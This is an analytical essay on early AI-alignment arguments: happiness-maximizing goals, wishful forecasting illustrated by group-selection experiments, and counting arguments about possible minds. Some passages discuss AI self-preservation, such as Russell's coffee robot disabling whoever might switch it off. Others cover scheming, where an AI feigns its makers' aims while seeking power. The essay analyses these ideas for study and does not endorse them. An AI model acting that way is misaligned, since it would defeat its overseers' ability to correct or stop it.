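In the formula for reinforcement learning, this weight is γ. A low γ makes a machine impatient, and a γ close to 1 makes it patient. Suppose an ordinary life gives 1 unit of reward each day, a drug gives 10 today and −1 on every later day, and a permanent electrode gives 10 every day. If each goes on forever, the totals are:

| | Impatient machine, γ = 0.5 | Patient machine, γ = 0.99 |
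|---|---|---|
| Ordinary life | 2 | 100 |
| Drug | 9 | −89 |
| Permanent electrode | 20 | 1,000 |

The impatient machine prefers the drug to ordinary life, while the patient machine avoids it. But patience doesn't help with the electrode, which scores ten times as much as ordinary life for both machines. Hibbard's weighting therefore solves the problem of pleasures that cause misery later, but not the one Powell raised.

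Hibbard instead replied to Powell by appealing to what the machine would recognise as satisfaction. People look for an active life with friends, love, meaningful work and curious conversation, and Hibbard expected the AI to look for the same things. Powell objected that he would leave people's brains alone because he cared what they said they wanted, whereas the AI cared only about what made them happy. Hibbard answered that what people say is an important part of how they express their emotions.

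This is a better answer than the patient machine, because a recogniser that worked as Hibbard hoped would give the electrode a low score. But it relies on love, work and curiosity, the sort of values that Yudkowsky said happiness leaves out. It also doesn't protect people from deception. Nozick's deceived spouse and parent is socially active, feels loved, has work that seems meaningful, and says that life is good. To give this life a lower score, the recogniser would have to check whether the love was real, and it would then be measuring something other than the person's satisfaction.

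Hibbard's rule for combining people's happiness causes another difficulty. Following the philosopher John Rawls, he wanted machines to put the least happy people first. He saw that someone who could never be consoled might then take up all the machine's effort, and said that designers should avoid this. But he also counted the dead as maximally unhappy. Once anybody has died, the lowest score can never rise, and a machine that only tried to raise it would have no reason to do anything for the living. A designer could fix this by having the machine move on to the next-worst-off person.

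### Where does happiness end?

Yudkowsky expected people who defended happiness as the goal to say that electrodes don't produce "real" happiness. He compared this reply to the "no true Scotsman" fallacy, in which someone claims that no Scotsman would do a certain thing, then says that one who did it isn't a true Scotsman. He asked whether these defenders would have called the pleasure of cocaine happiness if the question had come up in another context.

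One of his readers, who had tried cocaine once, said they would not classify the euphoria as real happiness because they knew it came from a drug. But if somebody had secretly given them the drug after they saved a life, they would probably have called the same feeling "happiness proper". So whether they called the feeling happiness depended partly on what they believed had caused it.

In the example of the daughter's lost ship, the parent feels the same pride the day before the accident and the day after it. If the pride was real happiness before and isn't now, then whether a person is happy can depend on events light years away. Yudkowsky thought that anyone who accepted this, and who also ruled out rewired brains and allowed for times when sadness is right, was just using "happy" to mean "good". In *Happiness maximizer*, he sketches the same shift in a note for a future article, where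 the goal changes from smiley faces to pleasure, then happiness, then "true happiness", and finally an instruction to do what I mean.

Psychologists also dispute what counts as happiness. Hibbard acknowledged a debate about the best definition of well-being, and in his reply to Powell he cited a distinction between hedonic well-being, roughly pleasure, and eudaimonic well-being, roughly living well. A reader of *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)* proposed defining happiness as a gradual signal that a person's desires are being met. Another reader brought up lottery winners, who get something they strongly wanted but often don't seem happier later. The first replied that winners are very happy for a while, and that nobody should expect the signal to last a year. A designer would have to decide how long the signal should last, and an AI rewarded for a week of delight would act very differently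 from one rewarded for contentment in old age.

An AI whose only goal is happiness must also distinguish minds from things that only resemble them. Yudkowsky imagined a tiny "Super Happy Agent" that consists mostly of a reward centre holding a large number. Whether it feels anything is a question about consciousness, and examples of happy and unhappy people do not settle it, because none of those people resembles the agent.

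### If the hedonists are right

Yudkowsky asked whether people wished to turn themselves into a universe of brains wired for maximum happiness. He clearly expected them to say no, but one reader replied, "Why not just bite the bullet and say yes?"

Others share that reader's view. *Wireheading as a Possible Contributor to Civilizational Decline* notes that many utilitarian philosophers have written favourably about stimulating the brain's pleasure centres directly. HedWeb's *The Hedonistic Imperative* looks forward to matter and energy becoming "life-loving super-beings animated by gradients of well-being". It predicts that these beings will have very diverse states of mind, so this future is not quite a galaxy of identical jars, though it is much closer to one than most people would like.

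Academic hedonists usually defend a narrower claim, that pleasure is the only thing that makes a life good for the person living it. They have several replies to Nozick:

- Matthew Silverstein argued that the pursuit of pleasure shapes all our desires, including the desire to stay in touch with reality. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects, this requires unconscious motives for which there is little evidence.
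- Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer suggested that people prefer the real life because it does some good for others, which makes it morally better without making it better for the person living it. That would explain a preference for a real scientist over a simulated one, but not so easily the pity people feel for Nozick's deceived parent.
- Ben Bramble doubted that a machine could supply the full pleasures of love and friendship, and feared that wiping a person's memory might amount to killing them. Both worries break the rules of Nozick's example, though they would be sensible worries about a real machine.

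Bramble (2016), in *The Experience Machine*, also suggests that the example may be a problem for the main rival theory, that a good life consists in getting what one wants. Some people do want to plug in, and that theory seems to imply that the machine would be good for them.

Roger Crisp, a prominent hedonist, posed the hardest form of the problem for his own view. One person writes a great novel, makes important discoveries, and is brave, witty and loved. Another has exactly the same experiences inside a machine. Hedonism implies that the two lives are equally good for the people who live them, and most readers find that hard to believe. A hedonist has to say that these readers are mistaken, and surveys of what people prefer cannot prove the hedonist wrong.

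If hedonism is true, truth and freedom matter only as sources of pleasure, so the fact that a happiness-maximizing AI would sacrifice them is no objection to it. The objection about stimulated brains also loses much of its force, because people may hate the idea now but would not be unhappy afterwards. Even so, the narrower claim that only pleasure is good for a person does not justify replacing people with happier minds. A person who dies so that a machine can use their atoms gets no pleasure from it. To approve of that, one must also believe that only the total amount of happiness matters, not whose it is.

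The objection about borders is more serious when happiness is the only goal. Someone who values many things might find some consolation in a future that has beauty or knowledge but little happiness, but a hedonist would find none. If the AI's idea of pleasure includes a large number stored in a reward centre that feels nothing, it will fill the universe with such reward centres because they take few resources to make, and the result will be worth nothing by hedonist standards. A hedonist therefore needs a correct theory of consciousness before handing the future to such an AI, and has more to lose from a small mistake than anyone else.

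### A true theory and a safe goal

Building even a correct theory of value into an optimizer might be a mistake, because the builders cannot be sure that the theory is correct.

A designer might be 60 per cent confident in hedonism and 40 per cent confident that truth, freedom and love matter too. One possible AI turns everything into stimulated minds, a future worth 100 points out of 100 under hedonism and 0 under the rival view. Another AI leaves people to live varied and mostly happy lives, which are worth 50 under hedonism and 90 under the rival view. Weighted by the designer's confidence, the stimulated minds score 60 and the varied lives score 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 90 = 66, so the designer should choose the varied lives despite thinking that hedonism is probably true.

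The result depends heavily on the hedonist's score of 50 for the varied lives. If machine minds could experience vastly more pleasure than humans, a hedonist might give the varied lives only 1 point. The weighted score for the varied lives would then fall to 36.6, and the stimulated minds would score higher. Comparing scores across moral theories is also controversial, since there is no obvious reason to treat a point of pleasure as equal to a point of freedom.

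A stronger reason for caution is that filling the universe with stimulated brains would be permanent, because nobody in it could decide that it was a mistake. If people keep their minds and their freedom, they can go on arguing about hedonism and still build the blissful minds in a thousand years if it persuades them. The delay would lose some pleasure by hedonist standards, but a thousand years is short on a cosmic timescale.

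In *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky favoured taking an AI's values from what people would want after full reflection, which kept this choice open. If hedonism is true and careful thought leads people to it, such an AI could still end up pursuing only happiness, whereas an AI built to maximize happiness would have no reason to stop if hedonism turned out to be false. A hedonist might still object that people are too attached to reality ever to be persuaded, in which case Yudkowsky's procedure would permanently give up most of the pleasure the universe could have held.

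## Why do people expect an optimizer to choose solutions they would like?

Yudkowsky thought many of the proposals he attacked shared a psychological cause. In *Anthropomorphic Optimism*, he argued that people predict what an optimizer will do by looking for a solution they would like themselves. His main evidence was that biologists before 1966 wrongly expected predators to limit their own numbers.

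### How a search turns into a forecast

Yudkowsky imagined a tribe that expects food to run short. A member might suggest that every couple have only one child, but would not think to suggest that everybody have as many children as possible and then hunt and eat each other's children, especially the girls. Nor would they consider chewing off their own toes. There are far too many possible plans to examine, and nearly all are terrible, so an efficient brain never thinks of most of them.

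This works well for someone deciding what to do, but it fails for predicting what a different process will do. A plan ranks high or low only by the standards of whatever is choosing, and the Outcome Pump's standards don't favor a ladder over an explosion.

People rarely make the mistake openly, by arguing that evolution will do something because they would. When told that evolution doesn't work as they do, they usually keep the conclusion and look for a reason why natural selection would produce the same result. Yudkowsky traced this habit to tribal politics, in which people gained by persuading others that what they wanted was good for everyone, and were more persuasive if they believed it. He summed up the process as "optimism in, optimism out", and thought the quality of the reasons hardly mattered.

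In a sequel, *Contaminated by Optimism*, posted on 6 August 2008, Yudkowsky disagreed with the usual advice that an idea can come from anywhere as long as one tests it afterwards. He thought that most of the harm is done by the time wishful thinking has suggested an idea. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely ways for a population to stay small, and a biologist thinks of only the three pleasant ones. Even if the biologist weighs those three perfectly, there is a 99.7 per cent chance that the answer is not among them. Yudkowsky advised throwing such an idea away and working forward from how the process operates, without aiming at any particular outcome.

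One reader objected that the real mistake is getting attached to an idea, wherever it comes from. That seems right when ideas are easy to test, since experiments can rule out bad guesses. The objection is less reassuring for a superintelligence, if the first real test might also be the last.

### The charge against Hibbard

*Magical Categories* accuses Hibbard of this error. Hibbard was sure that no superintelligence would count a molecular smiley face as a smile, and Yudkowsky attributed that certainty to how low such a choice would rank among Hibbard's own preferences.

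This may well be how Hibbard became so confident, but it doesn't show that he was wrong. He also gave reasons, such as his argument that a learner rewarded for agreeing with people would come to classify things as they do, and critics need to answer those reasons whatever prompted them. A critic who holds that the reasons behind an optimistic forecast hardly matter can dismiss any such forecast without considering its argument, even if the forecast is correct.

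Hibbard was also proposing to build the machine, whereas the biologists were observing foxes. Engineers who want a bridge to stand can usually predict correctly that it will, because they designed it to. Yudkowsky accepted this point when readers raised it. He said that his rule against starting from a desired outcome applies when one has no control over the result, and that a Friendly AI would resemble its makers because they had succeeded in shaping it. So the charge of wishful thinking depends on whether Hibbard's training method would have given him that control, which is what he and Yudkowsky disagreed about.

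### Foxes that hold back

Yudkowsky's earlier essay *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism* (2007) covers the biological story. In *Animal Dispersion in Relation to Social Behaviour* (1962), the British zoologist V. C. Wynne-Edwards argued that many animals keep their numbers low enough to avoid exhausting their food. He thought that gatherings such as the evening flights of starlings let animals gauge how crowded they were and breed less when necessary. In his view, groups that held back would outlast greedy groups, which would starve.

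The difficulty is that greed spreads within a group. Suppose that 99 foxes restrain themselves and have just enough offspring to replace their numbers, while one greedy fox and its descendants multiply by 1.5 in each generation. The greedy foxes make up 37 per cent of the group after ten generations and 97 per cent after twenty. Restraint can survive only if greedy groups die out faster than greed spreads, and a single greedy fox arriving from a neighbouring group starts the process again.

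The American biologist George Williams made the case against such explanations in 1966. In *Multilevel selection*, Charles Goodnight (2005) quotes Williams's rule that biologists should assume the simplest form of natural selection unless the evidence clearly shows that it is not enough. Goodnight is a leading defender of selection between groups, but he counts Wynne-Edwards's account of self-regulating populations among its "dismal failures".

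### Wade's beetles

Michael Wade, then at the University of Chicago, created selection between groups in the laboratory. He published the results in *Group Selections among Laboratory Populations of Tribolium* (1976), the paper that Yudkowsky cites. *Tribolium* is a small beetle that lives in flour and eats its own species' eggs and young. The experiment went like this:

1. Wade set up 48 populations for each treatment, with 16 adult beetles in each.
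2. After 37 days he counted the adults.
3. In one treatment he took the most crowded population, divided it into new groups of 16, went on to the next most crowded, and stopped when he had 48 new populations. In another he did the same starting from the least crowded.
4. In a control treatment every population supplied its own successor, so that only selection between individuals was at work.
5. He repeated the cycle nine times.

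Goldsby, Knoester and colleagues (2014) report in *The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor* that by the end of Wade's experiment, the populations selected for large size averaged 178 adults and those selected for small size averaged 20. Cannibalism fell in the populations selected for large size and rose in those selected for small size. Such differences can be hereditary. Giray, Luyten and colleagues (2001), in *Physiological Bases of Genetic Differences in Cannibalism Behavior*, describe strains of a related flour beetle that kept distinct rates of cannibalism for over two decades without further selection.

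Yudkowsky described only the half of the beetle experiment about small populations. The biologists had expected the beetles to restrain their breeding, but the beetles instead "adapted to cannibalize eggs and larvae, especially female larvae". His account is broadly fair but leaves out three things.

The control populations also shrank, from over 200 adults to about 50. A beetle that eats its neighbours' eggs gets a meal and removes competitors, so cannibalism benefits the individual whatever happens to the group. When Wade selected for small populations, he was therefore favouring a change that was already happening. Selecting for large populations was a harder test because the group's interest opposed the individual's. Group selection largely prevailed over individual selection there, and the beetles ate fewer of one another's young, as the old biologists would have liked.

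Wade's summary also attributes the differences in population size partly to fecundity (the number of eggs a female lays), development time and body weight, and it doesn't single out female larvae. If fecundity helped to explain the differences, the beetles in the small populations presumably laid fewer eggs than those in the large ones, which is close to the restraint that Yudkowsky said didn't appear.

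Finally, Wade chose groups for having few adults, whereas Wynne-Edwards imagined groups surviving because they had not run out of food. A population that eats its young meets Wade's criterion. The experiment clearly shows how a literal criterion can produce an unexpected result, but it tests Wynne-Edwards's idea less directly.

### Muir's hens

Selection between groups has also produced results that almost anyone would welcome. Hens in crowded cages peck one another, sometimes to death, and farmers commonly trim their beaks to limit the damage. In 1982, William Muir, an animal geneticist at Purdue University, began an experiment without trimming beaks. He housed each cock's daughters together, then kept or rejected the whole family based on how the hens performed as a group.

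Muir reported the outcome in *Group Selection for Adaptation to Multiple-Hen Cages* (1996). Yearly mortality fell from 68 per cent in the second generation to 8.8 per cent in the third, about the same as for unselected hens that lived alone. Other measures improved over the course of the experiment:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average days survived in the year | 169 | 348 |
| Eggs per living hen per day | 0.52 | 0.68 |
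| Eggs in the year per hen housed | 91 | 237 |

Most of the extra eggs came from hens staying alive. If the birds had survived for 348 days and laid at the old rate, each would have produced about 181 eggs.

In an interview with Prosocial World (2016), Muir said he had expected the result because of his doctoral work on flour beetles. When he had selected beetles that could survive on very little food in a group, the winners did so at the expense of the others. He therefore knew that selecting the most successful individuals can favour those that harm their neighbours. Selecting whole cages removed the advantage of harming others, since a hen that kills her cage-mates lowers the cage's total.

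A forecaster who had learned from Yudkowsky's story to expect something horrible would have been wrong about the hens and about Wade's large populations. The better lesson is to ask what the process rewards and which available changes would produce more of it. Muir's aim was productive hens in cages, where they stayed, and his criterion happened to reward peace between them.

Selection between individuals can be just as surprising. *Experimental studies of group selection* (2000) describes experiments in which choosing the plants with the largest leaves led to plants with smaller leaves, and choosing the beetles most inclined to emigrate led to beetles that emigrated less. This is probably because the traits depended on neighbours. A plant may have large leaves because it shades the plants around it, and a population bred entirely from such plants has no weaker plants left to shade.

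### What biologists now think about group selection

Yudkowsky called the conditions for group selection nearly impossible. As a general statement this has held up badly. Goodnight lists a dozen sets of laboratory experiments, on beetles, rats, hens, plants and microbes, and every one found a significant response. The responses were always larger than the classical models would suggest, and he gives two explanations:

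- Early models mixed the members of all the successful groups together and dealt them out again at random, which erased the differences between groups. Wade kept them apart, so the differences could build up over generations.
- The models usually treated each gene's effect as the same in any company. Goodnight selected communities of two beetle species living together, and the response disappeared when he separated the species. What had evolved was a way of interacting, and selection on isolated individuals can't act on that.

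He also connects the subject to Hamilton's rule, the standard condition for a costly helpful act to evolve:

cost ÷ benefit < r.

Cost and benefit are measured in offspring, and r is usually the relatedness of the helper to those it helps. Goodnight reads r more generally, as the share of the variation in a trait that lies between groups. An act that leaves the helper with one fewer offspring and gives others four more can spread if r is above a quarter. If every group contains the same mixture of helpers and cheats, r is zero and helping dies out. Muir's cages held sisters and half-sisters, so relatedness describes his result about as well as group selection does.

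*Abundant empirical evidence of multilevel selection revealed by a bibliometric review*, by Marín, Clark and colleagues, including Wade, found 280 studies that support selection at more than one level, 180 in the laboratory and 100 in the field. A study counts as support if researchers measured selection at several levels, even if group selection didn't prevail. The count shows that it is normal to look for group selection, but it doesn't vindicate the prediction that foxes would restrain their breeding.

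Programs that behave much like those foxes have since evolved in a computer. Goldsby and colleagues bred small self-copying programs in 400 groups. Programs copied themselves faster if they performed certain tasks, but groups did better if their members covered more of the five tasks. In groups that contained several lineages, the programs with the best-rewarded tasks evolved to hold back their own reproduction, so the others survived. This arrangement weakened when programs could move between groups. Groups performed an average of 4.5 of the five tasks with no movement, 3.0 when 5 per cent of offspring moved, and 2.1 when 20 per cent did.

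The old biologists were therefore wrong to take restraint for granted, but it was not absurd to look for it. Wishful thinking led them to an outcome that is possible under certain conditions, but it also kept them from checking whether foxes met those conditions.

### Is there psychological evidence for the bias?

Yudkowsky relied on the history of biology and his experience of arguing about AI. Psychologists have since tested several parts of the mechanism separately.

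The best-supported part of Yudkowsky's claim is that people think of good options first. In *What Comes to Mind?* (2020), Adam Bear, Fiery Cushman and colleagues found that the amounts people spontaneously think of, such as hours of television in a day, reflect what they believe is both usual and ideal. In *Morality Constrains the Default Representation of What Is Possible* (2017), Jonathan Phillips and Cushman asked people whether various events could happen. Those who had to answer almost at once were more likely to call immoral acts impossible than those who had time to reflect. This fits Yudkowsky's claim closely, although reflection evidently weakens the tendency.

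Peter Schwardmann, Egon Tripodi and Joël van der Weele tested the claim about persuasion in *Self-Persuasion* (2022). At international debating competitions, where teams are randomly assigned a side, debaters came to believe more strongly in the side they had to argue.

The last step, from liking an outcome to predicting it, has weaker support. Zlatan Krizan and Paul Windschitl's 2007 review, *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism*, found that people reliably predict a marked card more often when it would win them money, but that the evidence from other kinds of task was thin or mixed. None of the experiments tested forecasts of what evolution or a machine would do. They make Yudkowsky's explanation plausible, but don't show how often it accounts for optimism about AI.

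### Do pessimists make the same mistake?

Some critics say that people who fear an AI takeover are themselves projecting human traits onto machines. The psychologist Steven Pinker, in *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating* (2015), argued that stories of AI takeover project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. In his view, intelligence is the ability to find means to a goal, and it doesn't include the goal of ruling others. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, argued similarly in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019) that humans want dominance because they evolved in social groups where it helped them survive and reproduce, and that nobody has to build that drive into a machine.

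This is a good reply to stories about resentful robots, and Yudkowsky had made much the same point. In his book chapter on AI risk, he mocked old magazine covers of an alien monster carrying off a woman in a torn dress, as if a creature that evolved separately from humans would share their tastes.

It doesn't answer the essays, because the machines they describe have no wish to rule. The smile-maximizer takes over the galaxy because it can make more smiles with more matter. Yudkowsky told one reader that a paperclip maximizer and a cheesecake maximizer would both want to survive and to capture all available resources, and each would prefer the other gone. The desires for survival and resources both come from their goals of making paperclips or cheesecakes.

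Stuart Russell put this to LeCun in an online debate in 2019, using the example of a robot whose only objective is to fetch coffee. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that somebody will switch it off on the way. Disabling that person first would raise its chance of success from 99 to 100 per cent, so a robot that maximizes that chance will do so if it can. LeCun answered that only incompetent designers would give a robot that objective with no safeguards, and that designers could add new terms to the objective whenever bad behaviour appeared. A penalty for harming people would stop this robot from disabling anyone if it outweighed the extra 1 per cent. Psychology doesn't settle whether designers can keep adding such terms in time, which is the problem of exceptions again.

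AI systems could also acquire an evolved drive through competition. If companies keep and copy whichever systems are best at gaining money and influence, they would select for that behaviour even if no designer wanted it. But anyone who forecasts this has to show that the competition is strong enough, just as Wynne-Edwards needed to show that greedy groups died out fast enough.

Yudkowsky's readers applied the test to him too. One asked whether he had wanted AI to be powerful so that it could end death, and he said yes. Another asked whether that hope had influenced which ideas occurred to him. He replied that wanting a rapid rise in machine intelligence to be possible was no reason to conclude that it was impossible. The second reader agreed, but suggested that someone with such a hope should be less impressed by how many supporting arguments they can think of.

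## Do claims about all possible minds tell us anything about the AIs people build?

When someone assured Yudkowsky that an AI would have some human motive, he answered partly that human minds are a tiny sample of the minds that could exist. He made this argument in June 2008 in *The Design Space of Minds-In-General*. He considered "What will AIs do?" a trick question because "AI" covers nearly every possible mind except the human kind, and two AI designs might have less in common with each other than a person has with a petunia.

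### The map of minds

Yudkowsky described a map of nested regions, from the smallest to the largest:

- All humans fit into a tiny dot, since members of a sexually reproducing species can't differ very much.
- Transhuman minds may be much smarter than humans but are still recognisably people.
- Posthuman minds are everything that a transhuman might grow into.
- Minds in general include possible AIs too odd even to be posthuman.
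- Optimization processes include natural selection and, arguably, Hutter's ideal agent AIXI.

Yampolskiy (2014) notes in *The Universe of Minds* that the philosopher Aaron Sloman wrote about the space of possible minds in 1984. Yudkowsky later estimated the number of minds that could be described in a trillion bits or fewer. A trillion bits is 125 gigabytes, roughly the size of a language model with 60 billion parameters. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible descriptions, so there could be about 2^1,000,000,000,000 such minds, a number with some 301 billion digits. Each of them is a chance for "all minds do X" to be false and for "at least one mind does X" to be true. Yudkowsky therefore advised against claiming that all minds do something, or that none do.

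The number given for possible minds is too high, because most strings of a trillion bits describe no mind at all. A general statement also isn't false just because it covers many cases. There are infinitely many triangles on a flat surface, and the angles of every one add up to 180 degrees. Yudkowsky still needed to show that minds can differ freely in what persuades and motivates them.

### Why no argument persuades every mind

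He tried to show this in *No Universally Compelling Arguments*, which he posted soon afterwards. Suppose a transistor in a machine outputs +3 volts when the machine accepts an argument. An engineer could build a nearly identical machine with a trapdoor under the transistor. When the transistor is about to output +3 volts, a little gray man climbs out and sets the output to −3 volts, so this machine rejects the argument. No law of physics forbids the second machine, however good the argument is.

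Yudkowsky was arguing against the hope that any sufficiently intelligent AI will discover the true morality and follow it, so nobody needs to give it good values. He counted his 1996 self among those who had hoped for something like this.

Some readers later cited the essay as a refutation of moral realism, the view that there are moral facts. *No Universally Compelling Arguments in Math or Science*, a 2013 follow-up, points out that Yudkowsky meant his claim to cover mathematics and science too. The gray man can reject arithmetic as easily as ethics, but his rejecting it doesn't make arithmetic a matter of opinion.

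In practice, though, arithmetic differs from ethics because selecting for competence narrows the range of an AI's beliefs much more than the range of its goals. An AI with wildly false beliefs about arithmetic will fail at almost any task, so engineers will discard it. An AI that wants only paperclips needs accurate beliefs about steel and about people, but it doesn't need to care about people.

### Bringing up an AI kindly

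Another common proposal was to raise an AI in a loving family. In *Detached Lever Fallacy*, also from 2008, Yudkowsky compared this to a television episode he had heard about. A starship captain captures an alien ship that can pass through asteroids, pries a lever off its bridge and installs it on his own ship, which can then pass through asteroids too. A real lever would be useless without the machinery it controlled.

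Children who return kindness for kindness have inherited the means to do so. Similarly, an animal that grows a thick coat only in cold weather needs more genetic machinery than one that always has a thick coat, because it must also detect the cold. Children also do more than copy what surrounds them. Those who grow up hearing a mixture of languages without a consistent grammar turn it into a language that has one. Yudkowsky invited anyone who doubted the importance of such inherited machinery to try raising a fish as a Mormon, and wrote that a paperclip maximizer with loving parents would still grow up to be a paperclip maximizer.

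He was right that an upbringing works only on something built to respond to it, but his account of how an AI would acquire those responses has not held up. He assumed that programmers would have to write each response explicitly, and asked whether they were really going to write the code for a sullen teenager. Engineers now train language models to predict huge amounts of human writing, in which insults often provoke anger and favours often earn thanks, and the models learn these patterns without anyone programming them. A model trained this way can imitate a grateful child or a sullen teenager, so its makers still have to find out which, if either, it will resemble when it has real power.

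### Most minds and most of the probability

These essays refute the claim that every intelligent mind will be kind, because a single possible unkind mind is enough to disprove it. But they don't estimate how likely a particular training process is to produce such a mind.

Suppose there are 1,000 possible minds, 10 of which are kind. One engineer picks a mind at random, while another uses a training process that strongly favours the kind ones.

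| | Number of minds | Chance of each, by lottery | Total | Chance of each, by training | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind | 10 | 0.1% | 1% | 9% | 90% |
| Unkind | 990 | 0.1% | 99% | about 0.01% | 10% |

In both cases 99 per cent of the possible minds are unkind, but the second engineer will probably build a kind one. A third engineer's process might make unkind minds so likely that the chance of a kind one is one in a million. One has to study the process to find out which case applies.

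In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges accuses Yudkowsky and his allies of forgetting this. The essay compares their reasoning with a creationist argument that evolution could never have found a working protein because very few possible proteins work. Evolution modifies proteins that already work rather than assembling each one from scratch. The proteins for seeing red and green, for example, are about 96 per cent alike. AI engineers similarly start from earlier systems and from data that people produced. Gyges quotes a later claim that an AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own, no matter how it was trained", which would make sense if someone were drawing minds at random.

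That criticism is fair to the later claim but less so to the 2008 essay, whose stated moral was only to avoid generalising about all minds. Gyges also goes too far in treating the count of possible minds as the core of the case for catastrophe. In *Magical Categories*, the AI accepts a molecular smiley face because it looks like the training examples, and this failure doesn't depend on choosing a mind at random.

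### Which minds are within reach?

Phil Goetz, one of the essay's first readers, agreed that the space of minds is very large but rejected Yudkowsky's comparison with the petunia. The comparison rested on ATP synthase, a molecular machine that is essentially the same in animals, plants and bacteria. Goetz replied that this is only a building block, and that life makes very different things from the same blocks. Every English document contains the word "the", but that doesn't make *Hamlet* more like an English restaurant menu than like a Russian novel. His objection is sound, but it undermines only Yudkowsky's illustration, since Yudkowsky had claimed only that two AI designs *might* differ so much.

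Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, attacked the map itself in 2023, after Yudkowsky had described it on a podcast. Pope argued that the minds engineers could soon build occupy a very small part of it, for two reasons:

- Few learning methods work well. The best AI systems and the human brain both learn mostly by prediction, with a little reinforcement, although the engineers weren't trying to copy the brain.
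- Few bodies of data are large enough to train a powerful AI, and most of them consist of human writing.

Pope argued that real training explores little of the available space, and cited as evidence a method that adjusts a network of about 30 million parameters along 40 or fewer directions. Yudkowsky replied that it was strange to criticise an unscripted podcast for newcomers, and asked Pope to respond to his more careful writing.

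Pope gave good reasons not to expect AI developers to produce a mind picked at random from all possible minds. But we can't infer much about the minds people can build from how small a share of the possible ones they are. Even forty yes-or-no choices allow more than a trillion combinations. All humans share one brain design and learn from other humans, yet they include both saints and murderers. Showing that the minds people can build are mostly kind would require evidence about their goals as well as their similarity to one another.

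### A parody about addition

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argued against this style of argument in general. They criticised a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith on "scheming", in which an AI pretends to share its makers' aims while planning to gain power. Carlsmith argued that a very wide range of goals could lead an AI to scheme, whereas an AI that behaves well without scheming needs fairly specific goals. On this argument, training might well produce a schemer if nothing else favours the specific goals.

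Belrose and Pope applied the same reasoning to a real network that had learned to add pairs of four-digit numbers:

- possible problems: 10,000 × 10,000 = 100,000,000
- possible answers to each problem: 19,999
- problems used in training: 992
- rules that answer all 992 correctly: 19,999^99,999,008

Nearly all of these rules give wrong answers to nearly all the other problems. If training picked a rule at random, the network would almost certainly fail on new problems, but such networks do learn to solve problems they haven't seen.

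Networks can represent the bad rules. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained some that were nearly perfect on their training examples but no better than a coin toss on new ones. Ordinary training on the same data reached 98.5 per cent accuracy on new examples, although bad solutions lay close by.

Belrose and Pope blamed the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every outcome when there is no reason to favour one. They pointed out that its results depend on how one divides the outcomes. Dividing them into "either it happens or it doesn't" would make any event 50 per cent likely. They concluded that the probability of an AI spontaneously becoming a schemer is perhaps 0.1 per cent or less.

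### Replies to the parody

Carlsmith answered with the example of Bob, who ate out in a city with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. Someone who knows nothing else about Bob should think it fairly likely that he ate Chinese food. Now suppose Bob spent another day playing golf in a city with ten times as many cinemas as golf courses. Guessing from the number of venues would have been wrong that day, but his golf reveals little about his taste in food. Similarly, the addition network shows that training favours rules that work on new problems, but someone still has to show that the same preference favours honest goals over scheming.

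In the discussion under the essay, Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher, and others argued that Belrose and Pope had counted the wrong things, because many different settings of a network can produce the same rule, and simple rules have far more settings than complicated ones. Suppose every program is 20 bits long. A rule that needs only 5 of those bits leaves 15 free, so 2^15 = 32,768 programs carry it out. A rule that needs 15 bits leaves 5 free, so only 32 programs do. A program picked at random would then be 1,024 times as likely to carry out the simple rule as the complicated one. Addition is a simple rule, so counting programs doesn't predict that networks fail at it.

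This saves the counting argument by making it a claim about simplicity, so it now depends on which goals are simple. One commenter argued that a capable schemer would give the right answers in training whatever it wanted, so its goal could be almost anything, including something very simple. Belrose and Pope doubted that anyone knows which notion of simplicity applies to real networks. They added that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs do, while a schemer must change its behaviour drastically in response to a subtle cue. Neither side has a measurement that settles this. Without one, Belrose and Pope's figure of 0.1 per cent is hard to justify, because refuting one argument for scheming doesn't show that scheming is rare.

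*Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) illustrates the trouble with lotteries by means of Bertrand's paradox. Draw an equilateral triangle inside a circle so that its corners touch the edge, then draw a straight line across the circle at random. The chance that the line is longer than a side of the triangle depends on how one chooses it:

| Method | Chance of a longer line |
|---|---|
| Pick two random points on the edge and join them | 1/3 |
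| Pick a random point along a radius and draw the line at right angles to it | 1/2 |
| Pick a random point inside the circle as the line's midpoint | 1/4 |

"A random goal" is just as vague until somebody specifies how training selects goals. A commenter replied that almost any sensible way of spreading probability over goals makes friendly ones very unlikely, and that this is a reasonable estimate to start from and revise with evidence about training. The post's author answered that hardly any of the possible sets of DNA for creatures at least as intelligent as a mouse would produce legs, yet evolution produced legs easily. The author accepted that counts of possible goals or minds are some evidence, but thought they should carry less weight the further they are from how engineers train systems. That seems right, and there is now a great deal of evidence about training to weigh against such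 counts.

### Counting concepts

The same criticism applies to Yudkowsky's argument from the enormous number of possible concepts, as his own example of eleven unlabelled items shows. If all 2,048 ways of sorting the items were equally likely, the designer's sorting would have a chance of about 0.05 per cent, but so would the sorting that accepts only the ordinary smile and the two molecular smiley faces. Each new cat would also have an even chance of counting as a smile. Anyone who singles out the smiley faces as the likely mistake is assuming that the AI groups things by shape, which is a prediction about its bias. The smiley faces remain a reasonable worry, but the number of possible concepts gives no further reason for it.

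### Do trained models share human concepts?

Yudkowsky expected learners to find everyday categories such as "dog" on their own. The AI researcher John Wentworth later developed a broader version of this idea, the natural abstraction hypothesis. It holds that very different learners will settle on many of the same concepts because the world makes those concepts useful. If the hypothesis is true, the map of minds exaggerates how strange an AI's thinking is likely to be.

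In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed a related idea about neural networks, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. A network turns each input into a list of numbers, called a representation, and gives similar lists to inputs it treats as similar. The hypothesis is that as networks improve, their representations converge, even when one network learns only from pictures and another only from text.

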